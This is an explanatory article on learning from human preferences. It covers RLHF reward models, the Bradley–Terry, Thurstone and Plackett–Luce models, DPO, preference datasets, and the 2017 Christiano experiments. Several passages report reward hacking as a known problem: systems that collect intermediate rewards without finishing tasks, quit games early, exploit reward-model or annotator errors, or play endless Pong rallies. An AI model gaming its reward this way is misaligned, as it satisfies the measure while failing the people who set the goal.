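# Learning from human preferences: pairwise comparisons, rankings and numerical ratings

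## Learning a reward from human judgments

Learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system takes its goal from people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. People compare examples of the system's behaviour or rate each one. A statistical model turns these judgments into a score, and further training shifts the system toward behaviour that scores higher. Companies that build chatbots call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and use it as a standard stage of chatbot training. Developers also use it to train robots and game-playing programs.

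Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines as a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The return is the sum of those numbers over the run, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce. Some papers, including *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*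 (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), instead define the reward function over whole trajectories.

The same scheme applies to a language model in a simpler form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the state and the response y as the action. The policy is then the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with a single action, so there is no sum of rewards over steps. The reward r(x, y) scores the whole response, and training raises the average reward over prompts.

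The procedure has three steps:

1. Annotators judge options that the policy has produced.
2. Supervised learning fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to the judgments, so that the options people favoured get higher numbers.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise those numbers.

The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, and a fitted model can score all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the three steps run at the same time, and new trajectories provide material for new judgments. Language-model developers usually begin by training on human-written responses. In the third step, they also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a policy that drifts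 far can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on the judgments without a separate reward model.

### Why ask for judgments

Writing a reward by hand is hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. A rough substitute tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites programs that collected intermediate rewards without finishing the task, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

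A person could instead demonstrate the task and leave the system to infer the reward. This works only where someone can perform the task well, and a system that learns this way struggles to perform better than the demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. The learner never sees that set, and if it assumes the wrong one, it may infer the wrong reward. A comparison avoids this problem because the learner knows which two options the person chose between.

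Judging behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Zhang and colleagues compare the annotator to a sports coach, who can correct a professional athlete without being able to match the performance. Similarly, nobody may be able to steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape through a backflip, but anyone can recognise one. With text, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. However, a policy trained from human judgments may learn to exploit the annotators' errors.

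### Four forms of judgment

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a room. In run A it moves fast and spills a little. In run B it moves slowly and spills nothing. In run C it drops the cup. To the person who wants the drink, the true values of the runs are 1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. The learning system has access only to what an annotator records, in one of four forms, and not to these values.

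| Form | What the annotator gives | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two options is better | B over A |
| Ranking | An order of three or more options, best to worst | B, A, C |
| Rating | A number or grade for one option on its own | B: 5 stars; A: 4 stars; C: 1 star |
| Graded comparison | Which of two options is better, and by how much | B slightly better than A; A much better than C |

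A pairwise comparison loses the most information. "B over A" and "A over C" are recorded the same way, although the true gap is 1 in the first pair and 2 in the second. The ranking combines three comparisons but still doesn't show the size of the gaps. The star ratings do, though not quite accurately. They place A three times as far from C as from B, when it is really only twice as far.

Graded comparisons use scales that range from coarse to fine. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared pairs of robot clips on a scale from −100 (a strong preference for the left clip) to 100 (a strong preference for the right).

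### What the numbers have to mean

Whether a missing or distorted gap matters depends on how the number will be used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes one can make to every number without losing any information the scale records.

An ordinal scale allows any change to its numbers that keeps their order. Mineral hardness is the standard example. If only the order of the runs matters, then 2, 1 and −1 can be replaced with 100, 3 and 0.

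An interval scale keeps its meaning only under changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a greater than zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change. With a = 10 and b = 50, the cup values become 70, 60 and 40, and the gap between A and C is still twice the gap between B and A.

On a ratio scale, such as length, the only permitted change to the values is multiplying them all by a positive constant, x′ = ax. This keeps zero fixed, so we can say that one length is twice another. To say that run B is twice as good as run A, we would first have to decide what zero means, perhaps a run that leaves the cup where it was.

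Ranking three recorded runs is enough if the robot will only replay the best one, but not if outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot's grip weakens when it moves slowly, so a slow policy ends in run B 60% of the time and in run C 40% of the time, while a fast policy always ends in run A. If runs B, A and C have rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the slow policy is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 on average and the fast one is worth 1, so the robot should go fast. If the rewards are instead 5, 1 and −1, the order is the same, but the slow policy is worth 2.6, so the robot should go slowly. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with the same structure, in which two sets of utilities rank the results of a walk identically, but taking an umbrella is the better choice under one set and leaving it at home is better under the other.

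So a policy that must trade a gain in one case against a loss in another needs interval numbers. In the cup example, the slow policy is better only if it succeeds more than two times in three. That threshold is the gap between A and C divided by the gap between B and C, which stays the same under any interval transformation. The same trade arises in training language models, because an update that improves answers to one kind of prompt can worsen answers to another.

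A reward usually doesn't need a fixed zero. It does need one when it is attached to single steps and runs differ in length, because adding a positive constant to every step then favours longer runs. Slow run B would gain on run A merely by lasting longer.

Training uses differences in reward, but comparisons and rankings by themselves give only an order. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to fit a reward to comparisons, infers these differences by assuming how they affect how often people pick the better option. Ratings look like interval numbers already, but an annotator's stars may not be evenly spaced, and Stevens warned that averages taken on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal.

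### Origins

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who worked in psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), showed how to place stimuli on a scale using only people's choices between pairs. Kaufmann et al. trace preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. introduced it independently. By 2012 some systems requested preferences between trajectories, but they relied on hand-coded features, and one learned from simulated answers. Christiano et al. brought in deep neural networks and non-expert human annotators in 2017. Others then applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising and by 2022 for following instructions in general, with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

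### Human preference data in 2026

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and little of it becomes public. Lambert describes a small vendor contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for about six weeks. Buyers discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems, and the default terms often forbid them to publish the data. Preference data also loses value as it ages, because judgments help most when they concern responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. According to Lambert, the most common format is a graded comparison, but developers often reduce the grades to "better" or "worse" before fitting the reward model. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets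 are the largest recent collections of human preference data released for models.

Public voting sites supply much of the rest. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see the output of two unnamed models and vote. Arena (2026) had counted 5,367,560 votes on text-to-image models alone by June 3. In October Arena reported that training on 5 million votes, together with explicit scoring rubrics, had lifted one open image model to second place on its leaderboard. Because votes from the same site were used for both training and testing, the result shows that a model can learn from the votes what Arena's visitors like, which may differ from what other people like. Arena releases its data in portions. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from between April and July 2025, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) added 6,390 votes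 on websites built by AI agents.

The French government runs a similar service. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the platform had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that about 89% of its data is in French. The team publishes the data under an open licence after removing conversations that seem to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Responses from proprietary models may be used only for analysis, not for training. Visitors can vote without an account, which makes participation easy but means researchers know little about who voted.

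Researchers are concerned about who the annotators are. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 40% of the participants in PRISM, a dataset spanning 75 countries, came from the United States and Britain. Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has broader language coverage, with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in it. Agarwal and colleagues instead used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial preference examples. Researchers still use older datasets too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026), a study of flattery in language models, drew on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022.

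Robot datasets are far smaller. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people watched pairs of video segments and gave 500 comparisons per task. Evaluators in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could declare a tie. They also had to explain each choice in writing, which the researchers found made the judgments more accurate. Annotators in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) chose their own criteria on one task, including speed, cleanliness and whether the robot had damaged the toast. *Robometer* (2026) generated trajectory comparisons from existing robot datasets.

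AI judgments appeal to developers because they are cheaper than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one human preference example at about $1.30, estimated from crowdworker pay in an earlier project, compared with one or two cents for an example that language models write and label. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. They trained three base models on each kind of data, and the human data never gave better results at equal cost. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarising.

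An AI judge decided those contests, and it could favour data that another AI had labelled. The researchers checked the judge against two people on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

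## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

To turn many comparisons into scores, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which Thurstone set out to explain why people's choices are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times doesn't always prefer the same one. Thurstone proposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, that this impression varies from one look to the next, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time.

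These contradictions make it possible to measure how far apart two samples are in quality, although nobody gave either one a numerical rating. The choices split almost evenly when the samples are almost equally good, and the better sample wins a larger share as the gap grows, until it wins nearly every time.

### From noisy impressions to probabilities

Let a and b be the scores of cup runs A and B. An annotator who watches both forms an impression of each run, equal to its score plus a separate random noise term. The annotator picks B if the impression of B is larger. How often that happens depends on b − a and on the distribution of the noise.

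Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the two noise terms are independent and each has standard deviation s, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × s. The probability that B wins is then

P(B over A) = Φ((b − a) / (√2 × s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this the probit form.

The simplest of the five versions of Thurstone's law assumes that the noise is equal and independent across options. In the general version, each option has its own amount of noise, and the two impressions can be correlated, for instance because a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples. This adds unknowns, and even if all pairs share a single correlation, the equations can't be solved for fewer than five options. Thurstone recommended the simplest version only for coarse work. The standard model in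 reward learning also assumes equal and independent noise.

That model, Bradley–Terry, follows from the same account with a different noise distribution. The Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). To find how often B wins, take each possible impression x of run B, multiply its probability density by the probability that A's impression falls below x, and add up over all x:

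P(B over A) = ∫ e^(b−x) · exp(−e^(b−x)) · exp(−e^(a−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into e^b times the integral of exp(−t(e^a + e^b)) from zero to infinity, which gives

P(B over A) = e^b / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b−a))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ(b − a). It equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches one as the gap grows.

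According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the 1920s for rating chess players, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the derivation from Gumbel noise came in the 1960s. Elo chess ratings are based on the same idea, and a score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The two models give these probabilities when cup B has a value of 2, cup A has 1 and cup C has −1. The spread of the normal noise in the last column is chosen so that both models give the same probability for the first pair.

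| Pair | Score gap | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| B over C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The choice between them rarely matters. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar, and Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found in *Reward Learning with Trees* that swapping one for the other made little difference when they estimated the returns of aircraft trajectories.

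In the Bradley–Terry version, odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 2.7 to 1 and A beats C at 7.4 to 1, then B must beat C at 2.7 × 7.4, or about 20 to 1, which is the 0.95 in the table. A set of 100 options has 4,950 pairs, but the model has only 99 free parameters, so it can predict the result for pairs that nobody has judged. Because odds multiply, however, it can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

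### Fitting scores to choices

The formula can also be used to estimate the gap between two scores from annotators' choices. If annotators choose B over A 73 times in 100, the estimated gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. With only 100 answers, this estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 1.44. Large gaps are harder to estimate because a few careless answers can badly distort them. Going from 73 wins to 77 adds 0.2 to the estimated gap, while going from 95 to 99 adds 1.7.

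Reward learning seldom has 100 answers about the same pair. It fits one function to many different pairs, often with a single answer for each. For trajectories, Christiano and colleagues replaced the score of an option with the sum of predicted rewards over a segment. If R1 and R2 are the sums for two short clips, then

P(1 over 2) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)),

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

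loss = −Σ [μ1 log P(1 over 2) + μ2 log P(2 over 1)],

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. When the annotator picked clip 1, μ1 is 1 and μ2 is 0. When the annotator picked clip 2, the values are reversed.

Suppose the reward model scores the first two cup runs the wrong way round, with 1 for B and 2 for A, and an annotator picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss falls to 0.31. At each training step, the push on the gap between the scores is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.73 before the swap and 0.27 after it. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change it most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

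The loss depends only on the totals R1 and R2, so annotators never have to mark when a clip went well or badly. Training still produces rewards for single steps because similar states recur in many clips, and states that appear mostly in winning clips get higher rewards. Using an undiscounted sum means assuming that annotators don't care when something happens within a clip.

For language models, developers usually take the score from the network's output at the response's last token (the last word or piece of a word). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) question whether it is necessary. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they propose a binary classifier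 as an alternative. They tested the approaches in more than 12,000 set-ups with six base models. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several finished responses, but not for reinforcement learning, as the choice between the slow and fast cup policies showed.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant shift. If we add 10 to every score in the cup example, B has 12, A has 11 and C has 9. The gaps are still 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities are still 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the loss on any set of comparisons does not change. Statisticians usually choose the shift by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero.

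When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the comparison unchanged, because the constant cancels. The constant would matter during policy training if the policy could make its runs longer or shorter. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all runs a fixed length. They had another reason for doing so, which was that ending a run when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal.

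Comparisons don't supply a unit either. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write both models as a function of the score gap divided by a noise parameter. Doubling both the scores and the noise parameter leaves every probability unchanged. The usual Bradley–Terry formula fixes the noise parameter at 1, so a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. A reward gap thus measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, which may differ from how much they care about the difference. Noisier annotators would produce smaller gaps for the same three runs.

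Because the rewards have no unit, developers have to rescale them or tune β, the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. If the rewards double while β stays the same, the penalty counts half as much relative to the rewards.

Two options' scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons links them. The comparisons form a graph in which each option is a dot and each judged pair is a line between two dots. If annotators compare cup runs only with cup runs and toast runs only with toast runs, the graph has two separate pieces, and adding 10 to every cup run's score changes no prediction about any judged pair. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether the best cup run is better than the best toast run. Shah and colleagues point out that the graph must be connected for the scores to be unique, even when their sum is fixed by convention. A connected graph can still be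 sparse. With 1,000 options, about 3,450 random comparisons are typically enough to connect them all, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

Scores can be infinite even when the comparisons connect all the options. Suppose annotators judge each pair of cup runs once and prefer B to A, A to C and B to C. B is unbeaten, so raising its score always improves the fit, and its best estimate is infinite. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other group. The method therefore needs some upsets, in which a lower-ranked option beats a higher-ranked one. If annotators are perfectly consistent, we can learn the order of the options from their answers, but not how far apart the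 options are.

The standard remedy is to penalize large scores, or equivalently to assume a prior belief that scores are moderate. The penalty keeps every score finite, but where annotators never disagree, it also determines how far apart the scores are. Christiano and colleagues penalized the network's weights and adjusted the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

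In language-model data, annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't link responses to different prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under the usual objective of reward minus penalty. The best policy stays the same because the policy chooses only the response, and every response to a given prompt gets the same bonus.

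A score of 3 for an answer to a cooking question and 1 for an answer to a coding question doesn't show that the cooking answer was better. A neural network's scores appear to be on one scale because the network shares parameters across prompts, but *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that comparing scores across domains has no grounding if the annotators never compared answers across domains.

### Ties, unanswerable pairs and slips

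Thurstone's method allowed no answer of "equal", and the basic Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to one, but annotators often want to give that answer. Christiano and colleagues let theirs choose "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, setting μ1 and μ2 to 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the two clips have equal scores, so training pulls the scores together. They left out the "can't tell" answers. The instructions for a pendulum-balancing task illustrate the difference. If the pendulum has fallen in both clips, they are equally bad, so a tie gives information about the reward. If it has swung off the side of the screen, the annotator can't tell how good the clip is.

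Counting a tie as half a vote for each item is a workaround, since the model still gives ties no probability of their own, but two extensions from around 1970 do. In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge declares a tie if the difference between the two impressions is too small to notice, meaning below a threshold α. The probability that B wins becomes σ(b − a − α). The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which preserves the original model's ratio of wins to losses.

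In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) set both models so that equally good options tie half the time. With that setting, B and A would tie 42% of the time under Rao–Kupper and 47% under Davidson. B and C, which are further apart in strength, would tie 11% of the time under Rao–Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

Developers commonly discard close pairs. Llama 3's developers, for example, kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. Chen and colleagues tested the practice on translation and summarising with DPO. Adding near-equal pairs, with the marginally better response labelled as the winner, made the results worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using either extended model avoided this decline and kept the policy closer to its starting point. The near-equal pairs were identified by automatic quality scores in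 translation and by a trained model's reward gaps in summarising, so the experiment doesn't show whether ties declared by people would have the same effect. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties and notes the lack of human-labelled data that includes them.

Annotators also make mistakes unrelated to how close the options are. Under the plain model, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. At a gap of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000, and a single mistaken key press adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. The cup probabilities become 0.71, 0.84 and 0.91. Every choice now has a probability of at least 0.05, so a single answer can add at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. The correction is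 crude because it assumes the same error rate for all annotators and all pairs.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tested the approach on tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the learner. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared clips of 1 to 2 seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and given a short guide for each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they judged movement to the right first and used height to break ties. For Atari games, they played the game for five minutes before comparing clips and were told to ignore how many lives the player had left.

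Each task had two reference points: ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and a synthetic annotator, a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 labels came close to training on the true reward, though the results were less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The researchers guessed that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. However, each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks.

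The seven Atari games were harder, and the contractors gave 5,500 labels for each. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 synthetic labels worked as well or nearly as well as training with the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels approached that performance more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, though the policy improved a good deal. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The policy trained with human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained with human labels did better than the same kind of learner trained with the true reward. The game gives reward only for passing cars, which random exploration rarely achieves, while people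 rewarded any progress towards passing one.

The researchers then used their own feedback to teach behaviours that had no reward function, so they could judge the results only by watching them. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 queries, in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep level with other cars for much of the time, although changes of scenery disrupted this behaviour.

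To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed or replaced them one at a time, using synthetic labels throughout.

*Random queries.* The full system trained three reward models and selected the pairs on which their predictions differed most for people to compare. On some tasks, selecting pairs at random worked better.

The researchers also tried a single reward model instead of an ensemble of three, with queries chosen at random. In another version, they removed the penalty on weights and used only dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to prevent overfitting. Early trials had persuaded them that the ensemble and the penalty helped, but the paper plots the results without drawing a conclusion about either.

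Collecting labels only at the start worked badly. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and the reward model captures only part of the goal. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

On the robot tasks, showing people single frames instead of clips would have required far more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips were more informative than shorter ones, but less informative per frame. People also needed some time to understand what they were looking at, so very short clips saved little effort. The researchers chose the shortest clip length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to length.

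When the program supplied each clip's exact total reward instead of comparisons, the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising squared error. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. Human error was not the cause, since the program's numbers were exact. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced all rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The experiment did not test how well people would supply such numbers.

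At US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, against about $25 for the computing. Human feedback for deep reinforcement learning had become affordable.

### What later work kept and changed

Language-model training still uses the core of the method: a score for each option, the logistic function of the score gap and the cross-entropy loss. Most of the rest is different. According to Liu and colleagues, the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, replaced the earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms. The standard loss makes no allowance for random answers.

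The biggest departure is that language-model developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, which is close to the setup that failed on Pong. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy reduces the risk by keeping responses similar to those that annotators judged. Bewley and colleagues changed the reward model instead, replacing the neural network with a decision tree of about 20 leaves, small enough for a person to read. They found it broadly competitive on aircraft-handling tasks.

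DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual objective, average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy π₀. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

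−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss depends only on probabilities that language models can compute, so ordinary supervised training is enough. A response's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If β is 0.1, a score gap of 1 between two responses means that training has multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. For long responses, small changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

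Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. DPO still relies on every assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, including that each response has a single score. Liu and colleagues concluded from later theoretical work that neither DPO nor training a separate reward model is better in general. A separate reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the preference model is wrong, while DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent what people prefer.

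## Rankings of more than two options

A ranking puts three or more options in order from best to worst. An annotator who has read four answers to a prompt can order all four without reading anything else, and the order settles every pair among them. The usual statistical model for this kind of judgment is Plackett–Luce, which Plackett and Luce introduced independently, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best option, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. If r1 is the score of the option ranked first, r2 the score of the second and so on down to rK, the probability of the whole ranking is

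P(ranking) = ∏ exp(ri) / (exp(ri) + exp(ri+1) + … + exp(rK)),

where the product runs over the choices i = 1 to K − 1.

The cup runs from the earlier example have scores of 2 for B, 1 for A and −1 for C. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 10.475. B is the first choice with probability 7.389/10.475 = 0.705. Once B is removed, A beats C with probability 2.718/3.086 = 0.881. The order B, A, C therefore has probability 0.705 × 0.881, or about 0.62. The next most likely order, A, B, C, has probability 0.25, and the reverse order, C, A, B, has probability below 0.01.

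With two options, the Plackett–Luce formula is the Bradley–Terry model. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) points out that adding Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the results produces Plackett–Luce rankings. So, like Bradley–Terry, the model describes an annotator who forms one noisy impression of each option and then sorts the impressions.

If the annotator ranks only the top few options, the product includes only the factors for those options. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training language models on complex instructions, uses only the first factor, because its data contain one response marked as good and no ranking of the others.

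### What a ranking carries and what it costs

Four options form 6 pairs but have only 24 possible orders, so a full ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits. A ranking of nine options covers 36 pairs and carries at most 18.5 bits. Since a single comparison gives at most one bit (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021, *APReL*), a ranking of nine gives at most as much information as about 18 well-chosen comparisons. The 36 pairwise results carry less than 36 bits because many of them follow from the others. For example, if B ranks above A and A ranks above C, then B must rank above C.

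Ranking nine responses together saves mostly on reading, since judging the 36 pairs separately means reading each response eight times, or 72 readings in total. The annotator still has to compare the responses. Sorting nine options two at a time may take 19 comparisons even with the best method, and sorting four may take 5. Close calls make sorting harder, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) gives as one reason why pairs remain popular with human annotators.

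Annotators do less work if they give only part of the order. In a best-of-K choice, they name only the best option. In a best–worst choice, they name the best and the worst, which gives a full ranking when there are three options.

| Judgment | Four options: pairs settled | Four options: most bits | Nine options: pairs settled | Nine options: most bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 3 of 6 | 2.0 | 8 of 36 | 3.2 |
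| Best and worst | 5 of 6 | 3.6 | 15 of 36 | 6.2 |
| Full ranking | 6 of 6 | 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 18.5 |

With four options, a best–worst choice leaves only the order of the middle two unknown, though those may well be the hardest to tell apart. With nine options, it leaves the order of more than half the pairs unknown. These figures are upper limits that assume every order is equally likely beforehand, and they don't measure how accurately people give each kind of answer.

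Group comparison instead shows the annotator more material for a single answer. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a household robot whose behaviour depends on a few weights, such as those for speed, exploration and safety. A user watches two groups of trajectories, each produced with different weights, and picks the better group. A habit such as brushing against furniture is easier to see across several runs than in one. The researchers report that group comparison was 17.8% more effective than ordinary comparison when people used it. However, their learner had at most five weights to find, and each answer could rule out a large share of the possible settings, whereas a neural network reward model has far more to learn.

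### Pairs from the same ranking

Many developers collect rankings and then split them into pairs so that they can keep the Bradley–Terry loss. These pairs aren't independent. If an annotator overrates run A, the error helps A in both of its pairs. Three independent judgments of the cup runs, one for each pair, would also be circular about 6% of the time, for example with B over A, A over C and C over B, whereas a ranking can't contain a cycle.

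*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a problem OpenAI had when training InstructGPT's reward model on rankings. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. When the developers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it eight separate times.

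To fix this, the developers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot, and training took less compute because the network had to score each response only once. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 pairs. Lambert notes that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. Averaging also means that a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, though it can carry four times as many bits. The interface encouraged annotators to mark ties, but the developers dropped tied pairs from training.

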